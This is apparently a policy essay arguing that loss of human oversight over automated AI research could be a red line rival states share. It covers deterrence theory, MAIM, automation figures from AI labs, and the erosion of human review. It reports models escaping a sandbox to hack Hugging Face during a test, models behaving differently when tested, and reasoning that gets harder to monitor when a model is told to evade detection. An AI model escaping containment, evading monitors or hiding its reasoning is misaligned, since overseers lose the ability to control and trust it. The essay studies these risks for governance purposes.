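# Loss of human oversight in automated AI research as a red line that rival states could share

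## Deterrence, red lines and automated AI research

Automated AI research is research in which AI systems design, train and test their successors without humans doing or directing the work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, claims to have reached that point, though both report moving rapidly toward it. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states should deter one another from fully automating AI research. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

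The usual argument for deterring automated AI research is that a state in control of far superior AI could subjugate its rivals. Another is that the research could produce a system that nobody controls, not even its builder. The first argument gives a state reason to forbid the research to others, but much less reason to forgo it at home. The second might persuade a state to limit its own research too, in which case rivals could share the same limit.

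### How a threat deters

Deterrence means keeping another state from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or bring unacceptable harm in return. Air defenses deter a bombing raid by making it likely to fail, which is called deterrence by denial. A nuclear arsenal that would survive the raid deters it by threatening unbearable retaliation, which is called deterrence by punishment. In both cases the threat has to be credible, meaning the other state must believe that its rival would notice the act, could respond, and would still want to when the time came, even though responding would hurt the rival too.

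A credible threat makes going ahead look worse, but a state still has little reason to hold back if it expects its rival to attack or exploit it anyway. Deterrence therefore also needs assurance, a believable promise that nobody will attack or exploit a state that complies.

A small inequality shows how these parts fit together. Let G be what a state gains if it goes ahead undisturbed, p the probability that its rival carries out the threat, C the cost to the state if that happens, and R the value of holding back. The state holds back when

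R > (1 − p)G − pC

Credibility raises p, a harsher threat raises C, and assurance raises R. States can also use the same threats for compellence, which means making another state stop or undo what it is already doing. Strategists generally consider compellence harder than deterrence, because the target has to give up something it already has, often publicly.

A red line is an act that a state has said or implied it will not tolerate. It is more specific than a general threat, because the other state learns which acts will bring a response and can infer which will not. The other state therefore has some reason to feel safe as long as it avoids those acts. Drawing a red line also commits a state to respond, since ignoring a breach makes its next warning less believable.

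Many red lines apply only to a rival. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, and it had no thought of giving up its own. A mutually recognized red line is one that each rival accepts for its own projects too, and knows the others accept. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 came closer to that. Washington and Moscow each agreed to limit their own missile defenses because the balance that protected both of them depended on those limits. A state that felt safe behind its defenses might be tempted to strike first.

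### What counts as automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They have in mind a population of AI systems that collectively designs the next generation, rather than the single self-editing system that the older phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests.

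Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human, and a developer that makes 10,000 copies of it. In theory, the copies would do as much work as a million human researchers (10,000 × 100), around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that progress would speed up in proportion, but they point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

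Such a large workforce might yield only a modest speedup partly because fast workers still have to wait for slow steps. In a September 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI observed that as automation proceeds, the hardest tasks to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power for experiments also limits the speedup.

A simplified calculation shows how much the last human steps can slow automated research. Suppose AI systems do a share s of the work 100 times faster than people, people do the rest at their old pace, and the steps happen one after another. The process then runs 1/((1 − s) + s/100) times as fast as before. The speedup is about nine with 90% of the work automated, about fifty with 99%, and a hundred only with 100%. The calculation ignores computing limits and the number of AI copies, so it is not a forecast, but it suggests that a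 developer in a hurry gains the most speed by removing the last few human checks, because they delay everything else.

Epoch AI, a research institute, developed a scale that helps distinguish assisted from automated research, and Anthropic has adopted it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI collaborates with people and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

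Research up to AL4 is still AI-assisted, since a person directs or supervises it. But if the definition requires only a human in the loop, a supervisor who approves results unread would satisfy it as well as one who studies every result. Where to draw a red line therefore depends partly on how much of the research people still review and understand.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring a devastating reply. They argue that the new standoff already exists in rough form, because large AI projects are hard to protect and a state that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to stop it before it succeeds. They recommend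 making the standoff explicit and more stable, with escalation ladders that each side understands and enough transparency for rivals to tell a destabilizing project from a datacenter that serves consumers. The proposal rests on both arguments for a red line, since other states have to fear for their survival whether a rival keeps control of a vastly more powerful AI or loses it.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's project preemptively. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear development. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the prospect of losing the project can deter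 a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. They also say that MAIM need not last as long as MAD has, only for some years until states can move to a regime they can verify. They argue that states should deter automated AI research in particular, and that they would clearly be justified in disrupting a rival's work once large numbers of AI systems are building their successors with no people involved.

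Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues have raised a harder objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its own program ends up about as badly off as one whose program a rival disables, so it has little reason to halt. In the inequality, R equals −C. The condition for restraint then fails whenever p is below 1 and success is worth anything, because risking a loss for some chance of success is better than accepting the same loss for certain.

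Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should tie their threats to especially risky routes, such as a recursion, and so push a rival toward safer methods. This is a good but partial answer, because what a state gains by obeying depends on the choice of red line. It gains nothing if the threat is against advanced AI as a whole, but if the threat is against automated research alone, it can keep its laboratories, its chips and its AI-assisted work, which lifts R well above −C. But the promise to leave these alone has to be believable, and a rival that fears dominance may not be content with it, since a state can also build a lead through assisted research.

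Critics have also doubted that the line is clear enough to work. Hendrycks and Khoja regard precise red lines as one tool among several, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that ambiguity deters, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Ambiguity is also less suited to governing a country's own laboratories than to warning rivals, because officials need to know where the line is to keep their laboratories from crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape a rival's expectations.

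David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the interval proves shorter, they propose that states set earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Both sides rely on forecasts, since nobody has yet observed a recursion.

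### How far automation had come by November 2026

Most of what the public knows about the automation of AI research comes from the companies that do it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Both figures measure engineering, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark distinguish from research proper in *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic post the figures come from. Engineering in their sense includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. A company could automate nearly all of its coding while people still chose every experiment.

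Anthropic addressed that gap in September with a prototype index of research automation. By the company's count, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the collaborative level, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Mint adds that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is already three times the number of copies in the illustration from *Superintelligence Strategy*, but Anthropic's agents are not a recursion because people still direct them. This suggests that the number of AI systems would make a poor red line.

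OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month, saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, the company aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Some of OpenAI's supporting data are hard to interpret. It found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent Codex spread, but acknowledged that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

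The closest thing to an outside check came on November 5, 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI but warned that this share was very uncertain.

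Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Research can therefore double in speed while people still direct it, so a rival could not conclude from the pace of progress alone that a laboratory had automated its research.

The twofold figure may be too high. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Staff polls put the gain far higher, at up to twelve times a person's normal output, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company because bottlenecks limit overall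 progress, as they do for the 10,000 copies.

Anthropic's published estimates had also been lower. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests and risks, put the speedup at at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so the size of the acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders cannot see.

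That dependence on the companies is the main weakness of all these figures. Anthropic built its automation index from internal records such as Slack messages. It has acknowledged that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

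Even METR's November findings require some trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. This concern is serious, and it would be stronger between rival states. Evidence that reveals how far a laboratory has automated its research may also show a competitor how to do the same.

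A state that fears only a rival's dominance has reason to worry about any fast-moving foreign laboratory, whether or not people are in charge of it, and to exempt its own laboratories. If a state fears loss of control, it has reason to worry about the point at which people stop directing the work, which could come in its own laboratories as easily as abroad. Such a state would see less value in G, the inequality's term for the prize for going ahead, even before any rival made a threat. It remains an open question whether a line that a state draws against its rival can become one that both sides accept for themselves.

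## The argument that uncontrolled AI research threatens every state

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's far superior AI endangers other states whether or not that state keeps control of it. Other governments therefore have reason to intervene even if they cannot tell whether control will be lost. The state building the AI would welcome having it under control, so only the risk of losing control gives that state a reason of its own to hold back.

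### Why a leading state would not apply the dominance argument to itself

The dominance argument starts from the military advantage that superintelligence might give a state. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, such as sensors that reveal nuclear submarines and missile defenses that stop a retaliatory strike. If only one state had such technology, it would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation, so its rivals might prefer sabotage to waiting.

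The leading state reacts to the same prospect in the opposite way. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and observes that Trump sees no reason to slow down because he believes the United States is slightly ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that respecting the deterrence regime would lock in the current balance of power. The United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance, or the chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

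A leading state might still hold back because its rivals threaten its datacenters or offer it something in return. But it would then be making a concession to keep the peace, and it would have no reason to continue once it could protect its datacenters.

The dominance argument also depends on how far apart the rivals are. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap would be decisive, because capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, a rival may steal the leader's model, and hardened nuclear forces may survive an AI-assisted first strike. A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy*, commenting under their essay, agreed that states would have less incentive to sabotage each other if they were confident the gap would stay small. But a small gap does not reduce the danger of losing control. Two evenly matched states could each lose control of a project, and close competition might make both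 more careless.

### The loss-of-control argument in five premises

Hendrycks and colleagues do not set out the loss-of-control argument formally, but it can take this form:

1. Fully automated AI research carries a substantial risk of loss of control.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Every state, including the builder, therefore has reason to prevent it anywhere.
4. Governments can see that this applies to their own projects.
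5. Rivals could therefore accept a common red line.

### Premise 1: the risk is substantial

Hendrycks and colleagues go further than this premise, writing that if people start a "full-throttle" recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. Developers would have to control the first step before they could control the later ones, and safeguards for current systems are only partly reliable. Developers also could not use their usual trial and error on the later stages, because repeated large-scale tests would risk the disaster they wanted to prevent.

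A safeguard that is good enough for one AI system may be too weak for a long chain of successors. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on the goals that people intended, and nobody repairs a failure, the chance that twenty generations in a row succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. This is only an illustration, because real failures would not be independent and monitoring could catch some of them.

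Present systems provide some evidence for the premise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals could produce the same behavior. A developer may therefore believe that a system shares the developer's aims when it has only behaved well in training. Leading systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, although a system could seek power without escaping control.

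In July 2026 OpenAI found that it had misjudged how well it had contained its own models. It had switched off many of their safeguards to measure their hacking ability inside a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to The Korea Times' *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for an easier way to complete their test. Nobody noticed the breach for days. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its systems, but much weaker evidence that a developer would lose control for good, since OpenAI had removed the safeguards on purpose and the models were pursuing a task it had given them.

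Others expect slower and more manageable progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge unevenly and through "a thousand incremental steps", because fields such as biology are too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. On this view, losses of control would be separate incidents that a resilient society could prepare for, although Mazarr accepts that some could seriously endanger the United States. The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical and asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable.

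Slow progress would help if people used the extra time to notice failures and correct them. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because each handover saves time or money, until they can no longer take the decisions back.

Their claim about the default also covers only a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. They hope that states will eventually carry out a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. If that could be safe, the danger comes less from automation itself than from haste and weak oversight, which a red line should target.

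The premise can also hold if the risk is much lower. Before the first atomic test, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Even a 1% risk of losing control would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review of the evidence quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that losing control is the default, but there is very little basis for treating the risk as negligible.

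### Premise 2: the harm would cross borders

An AI system is software, so it can cross borders without anyone carrying it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do, or hack critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world. Nobody has observed anything on that scale, but the breach in July spread beyond the company responsible to Hugging Face and apparently a second firm.

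One objection is that many failures would stay local. The most capable systems need large amounts of specialized hardware, so a copy of one might have few places to run, and good defenses could limit the damage. In work on resilience to AI risk, RAND describes relatively favorable futures in which resilience mainly protects profits and competitive positions. It also describes worse ones in which incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains and information systems, and some states' survival could depend on their ability to recover.

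Loss of control means that no human can reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, so an incident that operators can end by shutting down a datacenter does not count. A system that nobody can stop would probably not remain one country's problem, and foreign governments cannot know beforehand which failures will stay local. The severity of the danger still matters, because a minor accident in a foreign laboratory gives other states a reason to ask for an explanation but hardly a reason to attack.

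### Premise 3: every state has reason to prevent it

If an uncontrolled system threatens everyone, winning the race does not protect the winner. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree for an American government project to build superintelligence. Whether the United States or China pulls ahead, the result is "omnicide", the death of everyone, if nobody controls the recursive AI development. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses game theory to study restraint between rivals, reaches the more limited conclusion that a state is "partly self-deterred" if it expects to share in a catastrophe of its own making.

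However, states may care more about faring better than a rival than about how well they fare themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. The RAND researchers likewise found that fear of catastrophe does not deter "positional" cheating, which is cheating to reach artificial general intelligence first. Deterring such cheating requires a way to detect it.

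A state might even expect to gain from a disaster. RAND's work on resilience suggests that a country that manages AI risk better could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later. A government that cared only about relative position could see an accident abroad as a gain if it harmed a rival more than its own country.

This objection weakens as the harm grows. An accident that cripples one state and only hurts another gives the second a relative advantage, but no state gains an advantage if everyone dies. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for the worst outcomes and doubtful for moderate ones. It also shows only that each state has a reason to prevent a loss of control. Fear of a rival could still outweigh that reason, depending on how likely and how severe the state thinks a loss of control would be.

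### Premise 4: governments can see that it applies to them

The technical case for premise 1 is the same in every country. An American laboratory would have to rely on the same imperfect safeguards as a Chinese one, and it would be no more able to rehearse the later stages of a recursion. Manhattan Project scientists set a precedent for examining whether a weapons project might destroy its own side. They worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below Compton's limit. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because nobody can estimate the risk of a recursion as precisely as physicists could calculate the risk of ignition.

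Rendall and colleagues doubt that policymakers will take the danger seriously without concrete experience of it. They expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, much as the long absence of nuclear war has. Officials might also accept the danger in general but assume that their own engineers are more careful than others. Some may not know what their companies are doing. RAND emphasizes that a state cannot prove to a rival that it is complying if even its own government cannot see what its AI industry is doing. Such a government would also struggle to notice a danger at home.

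Accidents might change this. Mazarr expects a long series of incidents that reveal the dangers of advanced AI, including some in which models cause harm spontaneously, and thinks the first could come within months. A government would find it harder to blame a foreign rival's carelessness for an accident in its own country. But if the damage is small and engineers repair it quickly, officials might conclude that they can handle the next one too. Premise 4 is only that governments can see the danger in their own projects, whatever Washington and Beijing actually believe.

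### Premise 5: a common red line is possible

If the first four premises hold, rivals may be in an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but not otherwise. Each would hold back for its own safety, provided it could trust the other to do the same.

Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the American and Chinese race as a series of games. He began with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by working against the other no matter what the other does. In this game the two states sabotaged each other, even though cooperation would have produced the most economic growth. Potential "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes strengthened the incentives to compete. But when Root added dangers that accumulate over time, such as misaligned AI, he found that conditions for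 cooperation could emerge. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes a similar argument without the mathematics, that rivals can find more arrangements that benefit all of them as they come to recognize that they face the same risks.

The main objection comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' own case against a voluntary moratorium on AI. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that make AI hazardous, and that each side would continue in secret because neither could verify the other's compliance. RAND similarly found that restraint can fail even when both rivals would prefer it, because one doubts that the other will allow verification.

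A red line against losing human oversight would require less of states than a moratorium on advanced AI, which would deny their armies weapons they want. The red line would still slow research, and armies also want speed, but no army benefits from a weapon it cannot command. States would still be tempted to cheat to move faster, so rivals would need some way to check each other's compliance. Premise 5 is plausible as a claim about what could happen, but it does not guarantee that it will happen.

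### Four test cases

The two arguments can be hard to tell apart when the builder is a powerful and hostile rival, because both then support the same response. The difference becomes clear when the builder is someone else.

If a trusted ally of the United States with no wish to dominate anyone began fully automated AI research, Washington would have little reason to object on grounds of dominance. But it would have as much reason to worry about a loss of control as it would if a rival did the research. Hendrycks and Khoja made this point in September 2025, when they wrote that if a state undertook a recursion, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned", because a loss of control would threaten them too. This is a judgment about how allies ought to react, and they cite no case in which allies have done so. Washington might still worry about dominance, because an ally with sole control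 of superintelligence could become overbearing, and alliances do not last forever. But the example shows that a government can object to a project without regarding the builder as an enemy. Washington would probably respond with private pressure and technical help, or a request for access. A threat of sabotage could do more harm to the alliance than good to the project.

A state has a harder time restraining its own laboratory than a foreign one, since it stands to gain the lead. If it takes loss of control seriously, it should restrain the laboratory anyway, and it can use licensing and inspection instead of sabotage. A sincere belief that its own laboratory is safer would justify a lower estimate of the risk but not an exemption from the rule, since a rival could make the same claim about its own engineers.

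Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If Russia could establish that the promise was sincere, it would have less reason to fear domination, at least until another American president took office. But it would still have as much reason to fear a loss of control, because good intentions do not make a system easier to control. Promises about how a state will use its AI therefore cannot settle a dispute about whether the state can control it. Evidence that people still direct the research would help more, and may be easier to provide than proof of a government's intentions, which can change suddenly.

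A small neutral state has little chance of winning an AI race, but it would be exposed to a loss of control anywhere, so it has good reason to support a shared red line even if it cannot threaten either superpower. A small state might also develop the AI itself, perhaps because foreign companies have put large datacenters there. Even if it started with little military power, recursive self-improvement on its territory could be as dangerous as in the United States. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to cover projects in other countries, and neutral states would resent a rule that the two enforced abroad but ignored at home.

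### Self-defense or coercion

Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr have called the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They see the state pursuing total dominance as the coercive party, and the rivals threatening its project as trying to preserve some balance of power. They consider such a threat proportionate when that state might otherwise escape nuclear deterrence, and they argue that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war.

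This defense works best against a would-be conqueror. It is less convincing against an ally or a peaceful rival, which attacks nobody and only exposes others to a risk, like a man who stores explosives against his neighbor's wall. The neighbor may be entitled to stop him, but has to show that the danger is serious and that milder measures have failed. The neighbor's case would also be weak if he kept explosives in his own cellar. Likewise, a state that invokes loss of control to justify a threat has a poor case unless it follows the same rule.

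Even a justified threat would be coercive, and other governments might not accept the justification. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people now regard training an AI system as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as the danger becomes clearer, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something ostensibly harmless, though they think states might take the risk if the rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better ones. A state that acts before the evidence is plain may be wrong, but waiting may leave it too late to act. David Frelinger warns in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) that many opportunities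 for misunderstanding arise when countries act on expectations about the future.

The critics prefer measures that do not threaten an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Both proposals leave a government free to restrict its own laboratories, so a common red line does not have to depend on sabotage. But they could make such a line harder to uphold. A pledge not to preempt would rule out one way of stopping a state that crossed the line. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, which would make it harder for a rival to confirm that people are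 still in charge of the research.

### Safety as a pretext

A government that wanted to hold a rival back would have good reason to claim that its motive was safety. MAIM's proponents do little to dispel the suspicion that safety is a pretext. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they present the framework as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions, as well as to prevent escalation. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a game about attacks on a competitor's AI industry, which a state might launch to secure a lead or to stop the other side from reaching artificial general intelligence first. An attack to prevent a loss of control could look exactly the same, so an outsider could not easily infer the motive.

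Each superpower can find reasons to distrust the other's position. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces one of the later measures, the AI Diffusion Framework, to arguments for governing AI by controlling computing power, and says it was meant to keep forbidden hardware from Chinese firms anywhere in the world. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether an American red line would be another such restriction. On the American side, NIPP, a defense policy institute, argues that because China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, it gains when everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

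The best protection against a pretext is a rule that requires the state proposing it to give something up. A red line on automated research would most constrain the state closest to crossing it. If that state accepts the line for its own laboratories and lets others check, it sacrifices speed it could have used, which is some evidence that it is sincere. A proposal from a state that is behind is weaker evidence, because that state has less to lose and might welcome the time to catch up. NIPP's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it does not answer the loss-of-control argument, because China's motives do not affect whether an American laboratory can control what it builds.

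## How human understanding shrinks when AI systems build their successors

A laboratory can keep people formally in charge of its research while they understand less and less of it. They can easily lose the part of oversight called comprehension, which is knowing how a system came about and why it behaves as it does. Without it, a person can still approve a result or stop an experiment, but has no good basis for deciding when to do so. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that when AI "leads" the work, in the terms of Epoch AI's automation scale, a person can supervise it without understanding it.

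Human understanding can shrink gradually in any country's laboratories, without anyone choosing it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

### More output than people can read

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 research reports an hour and 500 people each read one an hour. Together they read 5% of the reports. If output rises tenfold, they read only 0.5%, although they read as many reports as before. The laboratory would need 5,000 readers to get back to 5%, and 100,000 to read everything.

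How much this matters depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose one report in a thousand contains the same mistake and the 500 people pick reports at random. They will see the mistake about once every two hours whether the total is 10,000 or 100,000, because they still read 500 reports an hour. But if only one report contains a serious error, the chance that anyone reads it falls from 5% to 0.5%. A small staff can therefore learn what typical work looks like, but will probably miss a rare error unless something directs them to it.

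Software companies already face a version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

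The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. As in the illustration, people did more reviewing but covered a smaller share of the work. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

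Developers reverted, or undid, a slightly smaller share of changes than before, even with less human review. He and colleagues interpret this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts can miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and their share can fall because the total number of changes is growing fast. Reverts also leave out any flaw that nobody understands well enough to notice.

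Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a similar but less clear pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI. Where they detected no AI use, the share of pull requests with a human review stayed near 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36% for those with it. This may mean that reviewers paid less attention, although longer and wordier code would also lower the ratio. The drop in review was clearest for accounts that used automation tools to submit very large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed about half of these pull requests in early 2024 but later reviewed less than 30%, or about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

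Researchers disagree about whether reviewers neglect AI-written code in particular. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people produced with AI drew no outside review or comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. He and colleagues likewise found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size by the same author. People may therefore look at AI-written code as carefully as any other when they review it, but they review a smaller share of it.

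None of these studies looked inside a leading AI laboratory, and the evidence from those laboratories is thinner. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code. These accounts are anecdotal, and Bodkin and colleagues use them to support their own proposal, but both come from people who do the work.

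### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

Reading all of a laboratory's code would not be enough to fully understand its AI systems. Developers write the program that trains a model, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, observe that nobody can yet work out a system's behavior by examining its code and numbers.

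People therefore understand AI systems mostly indirectly. They know what data and methods went into a model, which experiments led to those choices, and how the model performed in tests. A nuclear plant's operators can rely on well-understood physics if their records are poor, but AI developers have no such theory. When they hand over the experiments and design choices to AI, they risk losing the knowledge that has so far made up for their inability to understand the finished system by inspecting it.

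Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers can check for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accompanying documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The finding comes largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

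OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. A model can evidently behave better while becoming harder to check. But if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, the drop is less reassuring than it looks, because that reasoning had become a less reliable guide. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading what it writes.

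### AI systems that check other AI systems

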